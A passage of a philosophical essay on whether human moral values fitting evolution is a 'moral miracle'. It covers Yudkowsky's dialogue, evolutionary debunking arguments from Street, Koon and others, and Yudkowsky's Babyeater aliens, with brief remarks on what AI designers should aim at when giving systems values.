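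The marvelling speaker eventually accepts that nothing physically surprising happened, and proposes calling the arrival of love a moral miracle. The sceptic asks whether it is a miracle only by the standards of the morality that evolution produced. The marvelling speaker supposes one could put it that way, but meant that it was "immensely surprising and wonderful on a moral level". The sceptic sees no difference between the two descriptions.

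An event can be wonderful even if it was too likely to be surprising, because how wonderful it is depends on how good it is. When a healthy couple have a healthy baby, their friends may think it wonderful even though they expected it. The sceptic's reasons for not being surprised that humans love aren't reasons to think love less wonderful, and the sceptic doesn't claim that they are.

### Comparisons with a song and a puddle

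In 2009, LessWrong readers discussed the moral miracle again in the comments on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a post about persuading the public to take the risks of AI seriously. One recalled a song from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *H.M.S. Pinafore* in which sailors praise Ralph Rackstraw for being an Englishman despite all the temptations to belong to other nations. The reader remarked that the sailors might have sung much the same song in French.

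The song is funny because Ralph did nothing to become English. If he had been born in Calais, other sailors could have congratulated him on being French. Yudkowsky invented a species, the Pebblesorters, that could congratulate itself on its values in the same way. Pebblesorters care only about arranging pebbles into heaps of correct sizes, which are always prime numbers. When Yudkowsky wrote that it was a moral miracle that humans are the sort of beings who do good, a reader answered that it was equally a "p-moral miracle" that Pebblesorters are the sort of beings who do "p-good". Yudkowsky had already accepted this symmetry. He said Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, and asked why anyone should care about that.

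The comparison with Ralph works for humankind as a whole but not for individuals. A nurse who is patient with a rude man at the end of a night shift has resisted a temptation, and she could have failed by the standards she and her colleagues share. The comparison also assumes that having human values is no better than being English, which is part of what the speakers disagree about. Most people who laugh at the song don't think the difference between kindness and cruelty is as morally neutral as a difference in nationality.

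Another comment mentioned a puddle from *Is there an Artificial God?* (1998), a speech the English comic writer Douglas Adams gave to a conference in Cambridge. The puddle wakes up one morning and finds that its hole fits it so well that it decides someone must have made the hole for it. The puddle shrinks as the sun rises, but until it disappears it remains sure that everything will be all right. According to Dawkins (2001), in *Douglas Adams (1952-2001)*, Adams was making fun of the idea that the universe must have been prepared for us because we are so well suited to living in it.

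An approval theory's standard of rightness fits human values because it is derived from them, just as a puddle fits its hole because water takes the shape of whatever it is in. The standard would have fitted the values of any other species that had evolved in our place and applied the theory to itself.

Another comment called the moral miracle the "weak anthropic morality principle". According to the weak anthropic principle, observers shouldn't be surprised to find themselves somewhere that observers can live, because they couldn't find themselves anywhere else. But suppose a man faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He couldn't have noticed the outcome if he had been hit, but he still has good reason to wonder whether the shooters missed on purpose, because his survival was a definite result that he could have named before they fired. The moral case is slightly different. If evolution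 had produced creatures who loved cruelty, they would have been there to notice the outcome, and on an approval theory they would have counted it as a success.

### Odds with a target named before and after

Suppose evolution could have produced any of 1,000 value systems, all equally likely, and it produced number 417, which includes love, fairness and pity. If somebody had written down "417" without knowing the outcome, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 1,000. If the two had matched, people might reasonably have suspected that something had guided evolution.

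Now suppose the target is whatever value system the resulting creatures have. Number 417 matches, but so would number 12, a desire to kill one's neighbours. Since each of the 1,000 possible outcomes would match, the chance of a match is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

A match that was certain to happen can't be evidence of guidance. Imagine a woman who starts out 10% confident that someone guided evolution. If she had a reliable record, made before evolution began, showing that any guide would aim at number 417, then the outcome would make her almost sure:

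(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

With the retrospective target, she would have found a match whether or not there was a guide, so her confidence stays where it was:

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

She might reply that the guide she has in mind wanted love in particular, and would have been certain to produce number 417. But she described this guide after seeing the outcome. If she had no earlier reason to think that a guide would prefer one system to another, she must divide her 10% equally among 1,000 possible guides, each of whom wants a different system. The outcome rules out 999 of them. It also rules out the same proportion of the unguided histories:

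(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.1

If she is religious, she may say she did have an earlier reason, because a good God would want people to love one another. This helps only if her idea of a good God doesn't depend on what humans happen to value. The killers who hold value system 12 would expect a good God to want more killing, and they too would think evolution had gone according to plan.

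Carlsmith draws a similar contrast in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. Some people believe in independent moral facts that have no influence on nature, including human minds. Carlsmith thinks they have to say that they just happen to value the right things, whereas people who deny that such facts exist have no coincidence to explain. Others who believe in independent moral facts think people can discover them through reason, so they don't have to say that human values match the facts by luck.

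### Improbable in the way that a bridge hand is

Rigidification ties the word "right" to the values humans actually have, which makes the outcome improbable again. "The right values" refers to number 417 even when we describe a history in which evolution produced number 12. In that history, evolution would not have produced the right values, so its chance of producing them was 1 in 1,000. The marvelling speaker seems to mean this when saying that some other circle might have come into the world.

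Human values may well have depended on accidents of this kind. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues that our moral outlook reflects arbitrary facts about our ancestry, much as a whale's tail is horizontal because whales are descended from land animals. He uses this to cast doubt on our moral beliefs. The whale example also shows that an outcome can depend on accidents without being a success. Fish swim perfectly well with vertical tails, so ending up with a horizontal one instead was not a success for whales.

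Any bridge hand is improbable in the same way, because it is one of 635,013,559,600 possible hands of 13 cards. Players aren't usually astonished by their hands, because they had to get some hand. A hand of 13 spades is exactly as likely as any other, but it would astonish them because the rules of bridge made it exceptionally good before anyone dealt the cards.

If human approval makes things right, evolution produced both love and the standard by which love counts as good. The marvelling speaker instead treats love like a hand of 13 spades in a game whose rules were fixed before the deal. A closer comparison is a game in which each player's own cards determine what counts as a good hand for her. A player with many low clubs finds that low clubs are best, and her neighbour with the red queens finds that red queens are best. Every player would be delighted with her hand, and each could truthfully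 say that her chance of getting it had been 1 in 635,013,559,600.

The value systems were probably not equally likely. A reader of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* thought love, or something that feels as good, might be very likely to appear in any species that evolves intelligence. Yudkowsky himself guessed that compassion might be fairly common among evolved species and laughter much rarer. If 600 of the 1,000 equally likely systems included some compassion, the chance of a compassionate species would be 3 in 5, so its appearance would not be a miracle. The chance of matching the retrospective target is still 1, however likely each system was.

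### Being glad of the outcome

Someone who marvels that humans love one another can be glad of it without claiming that evolution succeeded at anything. But this gladness may seem circular too, like that of the boy in an old joke who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The boy has nothing to be glad about, because if he had liked spinach, he would have enjoyed eating it.

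Being glad that humans care about their children is different, because it concerns more than the glad person's own enjoyment. If parents had felt nothing for their babies, many more babies would have died of cold and hunger, whether or not anyone minded. A woman who is glad that this didn't happen is glad for the babies. She is judging by her own values, but no more than when she is glad that a neighbour's child has recovered from measles.

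One reader thought that love was also "sort of a lucky thing", because intelligent beings might have had nothing that felt so good to them. This kind of luck doesn't depend on already valuing love, since we could in principle compare how much pleasure different species get from whatever they care about. Another reader replied that anyone who mainly wanted to feel good should try heroin. It seems right that people who value love don't value it only for the feeling, but that doesn't show that the feeling is worthless or that humans weren't lucky to have it.

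### Whether humans are kinder than natural selection

When the sceptic points out that humans aren't always nice, the marvelling speaker replies that they are much nicer than evolution, and that even a moment's pity for a gazelle fatally wounded by a lion is enough to show it. The gazelle will have no more young, so numbing its pain could not reduce its number of offspring, yet gazelles never evolved to go numb at that point.

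Whether this comparison is circular depends on what it measures. Suppose it measures how often someone or something relieves an animal's pain when it could do so without losing anything. Natural selection never relieves pain for the animal's sake, so it scores zero. Humans sometimes do, so they score higher. This measure isn't defined by human approval, and humans could have scored zero too. If evolution had produced the neighbour-killers, they would have scored badly however much they approved of themselves.

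So it is a fact that humans are kinder than natural selection in this sense, and a Pebblesorter could confirm it. The fact isn't very impressive, since humans are also kinder than gravity, which has no mercy either. The marvelling speaker admits that being nicer than evolution "doesn't take much". A reader went further and objected that "cruel" doesn't apply to evolution, which can't care about anything or choose whether to inflict pain.

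The result also depends on the measure. If we compare the total suffering that natural selection and humans have caused, natural selection is responsible for a vast amount. Carlsmith quotes Richard Dawkins, who estimated that predators ate thousands of animals alive in the minute it took him to compose a sentence. But natural selection has caused this suffering over hundreds of millions of years, and humans have added wars and slaughterhouses in a very short time. The marvelling speaker's claim is easier to defend if it is about what humans can feel than if it is about how much harm they have done.

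The marvelling speaker also says that humans are on a higher moral level than evolution, but this doesn't follow from humans being kinder. The neighbour-killers could agree that humans are kinder and think less of them for it. Natural selection is much better than humans at some things, such as making eyes, so to call humans morally superior, one has to think that kindness matters more. As Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Could Anything Be Right?*, people's low opinion of evolution comes from moral intuitions that evolution gave them. The comparison avoids the problem of the retrospective target, but anyone who uses it to show that humans are better is still relying on human values.

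### Stating a target in advance

One could also choose a moral target first and then check whether evolution met it. It doesn't matter that people can only choose the target after they have evolved, as long as they don't change it to fit the outcome.

If the target is less suffering, evolution did badly, since there was no suffering on Earth until it produced animals that could feel pain. The lifeless Moon has less suffering than Earth. It is less clear whether the arrival of humans reduced suffering, since they invented anaesthetics but also keep billions of animals in cages. Someone could investigate this and find that evolution missed the target, which could never happen if the target were whatever humans approve of.

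How hard a target is to hit depends on what it is. Carlsmith illustrates this with the example of shaking a box of sand. Shaking will almost certainly not produce a castle, so the target is very hard to hit if good sand must be in the shape of a castle, and very easy if good sand can be in any other shape. Most arrangements of matter don't suffer, so someone who wants only an absence of suffering can expect, before looking at the universe, that most of it will be as she wants. Love, music and jokes require much more particular arrangements.

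It is hard to defend the moral miracle by stating a target in advance. If the target is simple, such as less suffering, evolution may well have missed it. If the target is a list of everything humans value, including love, fairness, music and jokes, evolution did well, but the only reason to list exactly those items is that humans value them. The longer and more detailed the list is, the more it appears to have been copied from what evolution produced.

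### Designers who can miss

Unlike natural selection, people who design AI systems can want a machine to have certain values before they build it. One reader of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* predicted that AIs would not care about the things humans care about, since they would have no reason to. Another replied that a properly designed AI should care about exactly those things, and that designers should "aim for the right spot", though where that spot was and how to aim at it were open questions.

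If the designers want number 417 and pick one of the 1,000 value systems at random, they will fail 999 times out of 1,000. That claim isn't circular, because what the designers want doesn't depend on what the machine turns out to want. A machine that ended up with number 12 might approve of its own values and marvel that its designers had chosen them, but the designers could still say that they had made a mistake.

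The designers can miss their target even if they can't write down everything they value, just as a man who doesn't know his measurements can feel that a jacket is too tight. But the circularity would return if they looked at the finished machine and declared that its values, whatever they were, had been the goal all along, or if they let the machine change what they wanted until they were satisfied with it.

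Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky the worry that a future not shaped by human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. The claim that such a future would lack most of what humans care about is factual and could be false. Calling that future almost worthless is a further judgement, which the machines might not share.

Matching human values also doesn't guarantee matching the right ones. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how doubts about moral beliefs based on their evolutionary origins affect different methods of giving AI systems acceptable goals. They favour what they call a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views influence a decision, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one of them being correct. Designers who took this advice would still have a target they could miss, but they would have allowed for some of their own moral beliefs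 being wrong.

The dialogue ends with children in the distant future asking their parents how they are able to love. The parents answer that they love too, and created their children to do the same, as their own parents had done. If the children keep asking, they will eventually hear about the first people who loved, who were created by natural selection, which didn't love. The later parents can fail to get loving children because they want them before they have any, whereas natural selection couldn't fail because it didn't want anything.

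## Independent moral facts and the coincidence they seem to require

A flood can leave a field better or worse for growing wheat even though it has no aims, because what wheat needs doesn't depend on the flood. If moral facts are similarly independent of human beings, as strong moral realists believe, evolution could have left people with better or worse values without aiming at anything.

This avoids the problem of the retrospective target. But most realists also think that people know a good deal about right and wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants. If it also gave people values that agree with a standard that has nothing to do with descendants, the agreement looks like a remarkable coincidence.

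### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this suspicion into the best-known evolutionary debunking argument. She argues against realist theories, by which she means those on which some facts about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, approval and judgements about what people have reason to do. A theory that extrapolates people's attitudes isn't realist in this sense, even though it allows that people can be mistaken.

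Street begins with how natural selection influenced those values. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Street asks us to imagine creatures who thought the opposite. They would have run off cliffs, attacked their own young, and left few descendants. She adds that chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed or shared food with them.

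Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to return favours". These tendencies influence the judgements people later form with the help of language, culture and reflection. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill young that were not their own, and females might not have held it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably have been different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and says her argument depends on their being roughly correct.

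A realist must then say whether the pressures that shaped our values had anything to do with the moral facts. If they didn't, Street argues, forming our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might drift ashore there, but the sailor would have no reason to expect it. There are far more possible value systems than the 1,000 in the earlier example, so she thinks most of our moral beliefs would probably be wrong.

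One might reply that people reflect on their values and have given up many that came naturally to them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she points out that people always test some of their values against others. A woman who decides to stop favouring her own countrymen may appeal to fairness, but natural selection influenced her sense of fairness too. If nearly all her values were wrong to begin with, comparing them with one another would not bring her closer to the truth.

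The realist could say instead that natural selection favoured people who recognised moral facts. It favoured good eyesight because an animal that sees a leopard can run away, and perhaps our ancestors also did better if they could see what they had reason to do. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She prefers her own adaptive link account, on which moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect, and a person pulls her hand away from a hot stove. Similarly, someone who feels that one favour calls for another tends to keep useful allies, whether or not her feeling is correct.

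The adaptive link account is simpler, because it explains people's values without mentioning independent moral facts. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral fact could have harmed our ancestors in the way that failing to notice a fire could. Most animals gain nothing from detecting some things, such as very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and would be worse off if they spent energy on it. Street also thinks the adaptive link account explains more about which judgements people make.

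| Judgement | Adaptive link account | Tracking account |
|---|---|---|
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | Parents who thought so left more descendants | It is true, and recognising this was useful |
| Outsiders deserve worse treatment | It directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it | No explanation, if the judgement is false |
| An object's being purple is a reason to scream at it | Nobody thinks so because it would have been useless | Nobody thinks so because it is false |

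A realist might answer that a reliable ability can still make mistakes, as eyesight does with mirages. But physicists can explain a mirage by how hot air bends light, and the realist would need a similar explanation of why our moral sense goes wrong about outsiders. Some philosophers still think tracking is defensible. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that all three of the main objections to it fail.

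Another suggestion is that our ability to recognise moral facts is a by-product of some other ability, as our ability to do astrophysics is. Our ancestors benefited from working out how the things around them behaved, and astrophysics extends that ability. Street replies that moral knowledge would need a similar starting point. If the original ability had nothing to do with moral facts, it would be astonishing if it developed by accident into a specialised ability to recognise them. If it already involved some grasp of moral facts, the realist has to explain where that grasp came from.

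Some realists say that moral facts are natural facts, which people could have evolved to notice. If goodness were the same thing as health, for example, natural selection would obviously have tended to produce creatures who noticed health. Street answers that we would still have to find out that goodness is health, rather than strength or obedience. We could do this only by relying on our values, and we would still need to know whether natural selection had pushed those values towards the truth.

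### Why Street gives up independence

Street thinks we should give up realism rather than conclude that most of our values are wrong, which she finds far-fetched. If facts about value depend on our attitudes, we should expect the two to largely agree. A realist thinks that breaking a leg is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it, and that natural selection somehow enabled us to notice this. Street thinks natural selection made us regard breaking a leg as bad, and that it is bad because this attitude holds up when we compare it with our other attitudes. She also thinks nothing was valuable before there were living things to value it.

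The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue also thought such a match would be too much of a coincidence, and so expected any standard written on the stars to differ from human values. Street assumes that people are right about many things, and infers that the standard can't be written on the stars.

Street doesn't count a rigidified theory as realist, for much the same reason that Lewis found rigidification unsatisfying. Her dilemma therefore doesn't apply to a rigidified approval theory, but such a theory can't support the claim that humans got something right that creatures with different attitudes got wrong.

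Street denies that her argument undermines her own position, even though she reached it with an evolved mind. She says she didn't need to rely on any view about what is worth doing. An alien with completely different values could reach the same conclusion from the same arguments, provided it shared our standards for judging evidence. She admits that this condition is a complication, because she thinks a similar dilemma arises for realism about those standards.

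Her reply defends the general claim that value depends on attitudes. It gives less support to an approval theorist who says that right acts are those that calm, impartial people would approve of. An alien could accept that value depends on attitudes without agreeing that the relevant attitudes are those of calm, impartial people.

### Agreement without tracking

Street assumes that a realist who thinks natural selection pushed us towards the moral facts must accept the tracking account. But two things can agree without either one tracking the other. Two strangers may open their umbrellas at the same moment, without noticing each other, because it has started to rain. Philosophers call replies of this kind third-factor explanations, because they use some third thing to explain both our moral beliefs and the moral facts.

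David Enoch accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) that realists must explain how people have access to independent truths about what they ought to do. He uses survival as a third factor to explain why people's beliefs tend to match those truths. Natural selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so if survival is at least somewhat good, they will tend to value things that are good, even if none of them can detect goodness. Erik Wielenberg offered a similar explanation for beliefs about rights in the same year. If every creature able to think about rights has rights, then any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

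Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), uses pleasure and pain instead. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People pursue what they enjoy and avoid what hurts them.
2. Those who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants, who inherited their tastes.
3. People tend to judge that the things they enjoy are good and the things that hurt them are bad.
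4. Pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain is usually bad for the person who suffers it.
5. So the judgements that people form in this way tend to be true.

Only step 4 makes a claim about what is good or bad, and Skarsaune doesn't try to prove it. He asks what would follow if it were false. If pain weren't usually bad, the pain of hitting yourself with a hammer would usually be no reason not to do it. If pleasure weren't usually good, opera lovers would have no more reason to go to the opera than people who hate it. Many of our beliefs about value would then be false, so it wouldn't count against realism if it implied that they were. A realist can therefore accept the result in either case without first proving that pleasure is good.

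Street's examples of evolved values also include returning favours, admiring altruism and favouring one's own group, which seem to have little to do with pleasure. Skarsaune replies that these have a weaker hold on us. Nobody can help thinking that starving is bad, but many Christians reject paying back harm with harm, Nietzsche and some of his followers rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouritism towards their own group. He grants that evolution may have misled us in such areas, and thinks realists can accept that.

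More seriously, Skarsaune's argument does not establish that evolution gave people the right moral values. Step 4 is about what is good for the person who feels the pleasure. A species that evolved to kill its neighbours would presumably have enjoyed killing them. By Skarsaune's reasoning, its members would usually have been correct that killing was good for them, because almost anything evolution had led them to enjoy would have been. This comes close to defining what is good for a species after the fact, as whatever it evolved to enjoy. To explain how humans came to be right about sparing their neighbours, a realist must add that other people's pain matters too, and show how natural selection could have led us to see this.

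Street anticipated the appeal to pain and argued that it fails even when we consider only the sufferer. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it is inclined to get rid of it, then its badness depends on that creature's attitude. If a sensation could be pain without this inclination, a drug might make a patient enjoy the pain of his broken leg. He would have reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it.

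Skarsaune thinks Street has defined realism too strictly. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel hold that when someone minds pain, it is bad whatever he or anyone else believes about it. They never meant that pain would be bad even if nobody minded it. On their view, a monk who whips himself and thinks his agony doesn't matter would be mistaken. This answer seems fair, and it leaves realists with a standard that people can fail to meet, since a whole society could share the monk's opinion and be wrong.

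### Using moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs

All these explanations start from a claim about value, such as that survival is good or that pain is bad. Critics object that natural selection would have led us to believe such a claim even if it were false. They conclude that a realist can't use it to show that natural selection led us to the truth, because she would be relying on one of the beliefs in doubt.

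Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, explains why debunkers want evidence for our moral beliefs from another source. Imagine a man who says that there are 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, then admits that he assumed the number was the same as the United States trade deficit. We don't know how many fish there are, but we know enough to disregard his figure. Debunkers think that natural selection is as irrelevant to independent moral facts as the trade deficit is to the number of fish. A marine biologist could check the man's figure by making her own estimate, but nobody can check our moral beliefs in this way if they all come from the same faculties.

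Katia Vavova, among others, has answered that a demand to check our moral beliefs without relying on any of them would, if applied to our senses, undermine our trust in those too. A man who doubts his eyes can have them tested, but he must then use his eyes to read the results or his ears to hear the optician. He can check one sense with another, but he can't check them all without relying on at least one. If he may trust his senses anyway, it is hard to see why he shouldn't use some moral beliefs to check others.

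Debunkers reply that we have a particular reason to doubt our moral beliefs. To explain why forming beliefs about fires and predators was useful to our ancestors, we have to mention the fires and predators. An investigation that relies on the senses therefore gives us reason to think that the senses are fairly accurate. Street argues that the best explanation of our moral beliefs, by contrast, doesn't mention independent moral facts.

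Debunkers say that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors are unlikely to be the true ones. Vavova objected in 2014 that debunkers can't compare the two sets of beliefs without some idea of what is true. If they may assume that pain is bad and that children deserve care, the two sets seem to overlap considerably. Without any moral assumptions, they can't tell whether the sets overlap.

### Koon's forbidden zones

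Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defends debunking against both objections. He begins with an imaginary expedition to a planet whose inhabitants are very like us. They have universities, hospitals and cars, but they have left huge regions of forest untouched. When the explorers ask why, the inhabitants reply that these regions are forbidden, and seem puzzled that anyone needs to ask. Anyone who approaches one strongly feels that she ought to go no further. Their philosophers disagree about whether the aim is to minimize the total time people spend in the regions, or whether each person has a duty to stay out, which other duties can sometimes outweigh.

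The explorers find large deposits of lead in one of the zones and conclude that the zones once contained radioactive thorium, which has since decayed. The radiation would not have made the inhabitants ill, but it would have caused mutations in their eggs and sperm, so natural selection favoured genes for staying away. Koon thinks that once the inhabitants learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that the zones are really forbidden. He chose an example in which his readers have no stake because readers find it harder to be impartial about their own morality.

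His argument against moral realism has four premises.

1. We have good reason to think that natural selection shaped our moral sense mainly to help people cooperate, and not to give them true moral beliefs.
2. If realism is true, this is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm its reliability in some other way.
3. We can't confirm it in any other way.
4. If the balance of independent evidence suggests that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we are no longer justified in holding the beliefs it produces.

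It follows that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Koon expects most people to find this so unappealing that they will give up realism.

The fourth premise concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone is judging a question rather than about the question itself. Koon gives the example of Alex, whose colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee. In trials, half the people who took it saw imaginary geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He can't use the geese as proof that the drug hasn't affected him, because his ability to see geese is in doubt. He has to set aside how things look and judge by the rest of his evidence, which implies an even chance that he is hallucinating.

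This example also shows how Koon responds to the comparison with perception. He doesn't require people to prove that their senses are reliable before they trust them. A driver who has never had her eyes tested may believe what she sees, but Alex may not, because he has been warned. Koon thinks evolutionary theory gives us such a warning about our moral sense, so realists who appeal to the goodness of survival are making the same mistake as Alex when he appeals to the geese. Without our moral sense, Koon says, we would have no more reason to connect goodness with well-being than with misery.

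To answer Vavova, Koon describes a man called Pete. A physicist hands Pete a clicking box and says it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete later learns that its makers designed it as a metronome and discarded it because it couldn't keep time. He should then stop trusting it as a detector, even though he still doesn't know what morphic resonance fields are. Koon's explanation is that anything designed or selected for one task is usually useless for most others, just as a heart is good at pumping blood but can't do arithmetic or keep off the rain.

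The explanation is less convincing than the example. Keeping off the rain is an arbitrary task for a heart, but recognising what is right doesn't seem an arbitrary task for an ability that evolved to help people cooperate. Most people think that morality has a lot to do with sharing, keeping promises and not hurting others. Koon replies that they think so only because of their moral sense, which they have to set aside. But someone who sets aside everything she believes about what morality involves, so that she has no idea whether rightness has more to do with kindness than with the colour purple, may no longer be thinking about rightness at all.

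Koon thinks the least secure part of the argument is the rule that Alex must set aside what he sees. Thomas Kelly, for example, thinks people should weigh all their evidence together, including evidence from a source that is in doubt. On that view, a realist may give some weight to how obvious it seems that torturing children is wrong. Koon accepts that he can't decisively refute Kelly, but points out that even on Kelly's view, a warning about our reliability can often undermine our beliefs.

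Even if Koon's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that human approval makes acts right. Koon suspects that morality is an illusion that natural selection produced because it made people cooperate. The inhabitants of his planet could keep the zones forbidden as a custom, like rules of politeness, or they could start building roads through them.

Dale and Saad point out that even unsound debunking arguments could affect which values people should give AI systems. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct, but who has misleading evidence that evolution has discredited them. It doesn't seem that she should build those values into the system anyway. She also can't avoid the problem by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because the argument also casts doubt on her judgement that the system should follow it.

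### Other ways to reach the moral facts

Koon allows that people can sometimes confirm that an ability is reliable even though natural selection didn't shape it for its present use. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have done much to shape our ability to read. But someone can check whether she reads accurately by writing a note, giving it to a friend and asking him what it says. Some realists have looked for moral beliefs that owe nothing to natural selection and so could provide a similar check.

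Michael Huemer proposed purely formal beliefs, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Shafer-Landau objects that we can't learn from such beliefs which things are better than others. He thinks concern for distant peoples and kindness to small animals are more promising, since they seem unlikely to have helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. But he admits they might still be indirect products of evolution. A man who rescues a hedgehog may be acting on a tenderness that evolved because it helped parents care for their babies.

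Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution discredits most everyday moral beliefs, but they exempt the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because they think evolution can't explain why people believe it. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how those beliefs could have arisen, and that he can offer one for this principle too. If such accounts are enough to discredit other moral beliefs, they should also discredit this one.

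Cofnas also criticises the evolutionary explanations on which Street relies. People who grow up together often feel no sexual interest in one another, and many writers think this explains the taboo on sibling incest. But the feeling concerns a person's own behaviour towards those she grew up with, whereas the taboo concerns how everyone should behave towards siblings, so the inherited feeling doesn't produce the moral rule by itself. Debunkers therefore have more to explain than Street suggests, although Cofnas thinks they can explain it without appealing to independent moral facts.

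Huemer offers moral progress as further evidence for realism. Societies with very different customs have become more liberal over time, and he thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberal values are correct. Scientists from different countries likewise agree about the planets because the planets are there to observe. But Cofnas can explain the trend towards liberalism without moral facts. Liberal values benefit many of the people who adopt them. As societies become richer and less violent, people also find it easier to empathise with others, and empathy has an evolutionary explanation. He concludes that the trend doesn't support either side.

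Culture might also have allowed moral facts to influence human evolution. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that in early human groups the majority together imposed rules on everyone, and that this favoured the evolution of a conscience. Unlike natural selection, these people had aims. Cofnas points out that if they had discovered moral truths by reasoning and enforced them for long enough, their descendants could have evolved moral feelings that matched those truths. Humans would then have met an independent moral standard without a great coincidence.

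There is evidence that early humans deliberately made rules to protect their independence and their common interests, so the idea that they based these rules on knowledge of independent moral facts should appeal to realists. But Cofnas thinks this probably didn't happen, because we can explain human morality without supposing that anyone knew such facts. A realist would also have to explain how the first people to make rules discovered what was right, since natural selection had already influenced what they wanted.

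### The price of avoiding the coincidence

An approval theorist avoids Street's dilemma by denying that moral facts are independent of human approval, so she can't call the match between human values and what is right a success. She can still use evolutionary explanations to criticise particular values. If a man learns that he distrusts foreigners only because such distrust helped his ancestors, he may stop approving of it.

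A realist can say that a species of killers would have been mistaken and that humans did better, but she has to explain how humans managed it. If she says that they evolved to recognise moral facts, she has to defend a scientific claim against a simpler rival. If she appeals to the goodness of survival, she relies on a belief that evolution would have given her whether or not it was true. She must also admit some luck, because natural selection was always going to make creatures value survival, and survival happened to be good. She may answer that survival could not have been bad, just as 2 + 2 could not have been 5. But this doesn't explain why natural selection favoured creatures who believe a necessary moral truth.

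Even a complete explanation might not give people everything they want from an independent standard. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends realism and includes a reply to Street. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if there are independent facts about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, this doesn't settle what to do. Someone could know such a fact and still ask whether to act on it.

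The loss of an independent standard matters more for some purposes than for others. A nurse deciding whether to tell a patient the truth can still consider what the patient would want and how the news would affect him. But someone who wants to say that a species whose members were content to kill would be mistaken about morality, and not merely that humans would disapprove of them, needs a standard that doesn't come from either species.

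## Attempts to specify a moral target without human preferences

Yudkowsky wrote the story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate points about metaethics, and invented for it an alien species whose members are content to kill their own children. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human spaceship meets a ship of these crystalline aliens, who send over a huge archive of their writings and pictures. An alien parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one in a hundred. The children can think and talk by the time they are eaten, and they protest and scream as they die. Their parents love them, and regard overcoming this love as a holy sacrifice.

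The humans call the aliens Babyeaters. The Babyeaters' ancestors farmed crystal and kept everyone's young together in pens, but they couldn't grow enough to feed them all. Tribes that ate most of the young raised more healthy adults, and they treated parents who hid or spared a child as traitors. Much later, the Babyeaters became able to alter their bodies so that each parent would have only one child, but they chose not to. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". Carlsmith notes that they endorse the practice on reflection.

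One officer asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong, and another answers that he doesn't believe it works that way. The novelist Peter Watts remarks, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, that the crew find it surprisingly hard to say why eating babies is wrong. If they say that humans abhor it, the Babyeaters can answer that Babyeaters approve of it. To say more, the crew need a standard that isn't just a description of how humans react.

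### Wording, choice and authority

Someone who proposes a moral standard can rely on human preferences in stating it, in choosing it over other standards, or in explaining why anyone should follow it. A kennel club's description of the ideal spaniel shows the difference. The description calls for long ears and a silky coat, and its wording doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, since even a man who hates dogs could measure the ears. The choice of standard does depend on preferences, because the club chose long ears over short ones only because its members like them. Its authority does too, since a farmer whose dog keeps catching its ears on brambles has no reason to care what the club wants.

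A standard can pass the test of wording and still mention people's wishes as part of the situation it judges, such as the wishes of the woman who hates surprise parties. For example, a rule against eating anyone who begs you not to doesn't mention human approval, and it covers the Babyeaters' children, who beg as clearly as human children would.

A philosopher's choice of moral standard depends on human preferences only if she can give no other reason for it when a Babyeater asks why she uses her standard instead of his. This test concerns how she justifies the standard, so she can pass it even if she first took an interest in the standard because she is human.

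A standard has independent authority if it gives a reason even to someone who doesn't care about it and whose species doesn't either.

### Listing what is good

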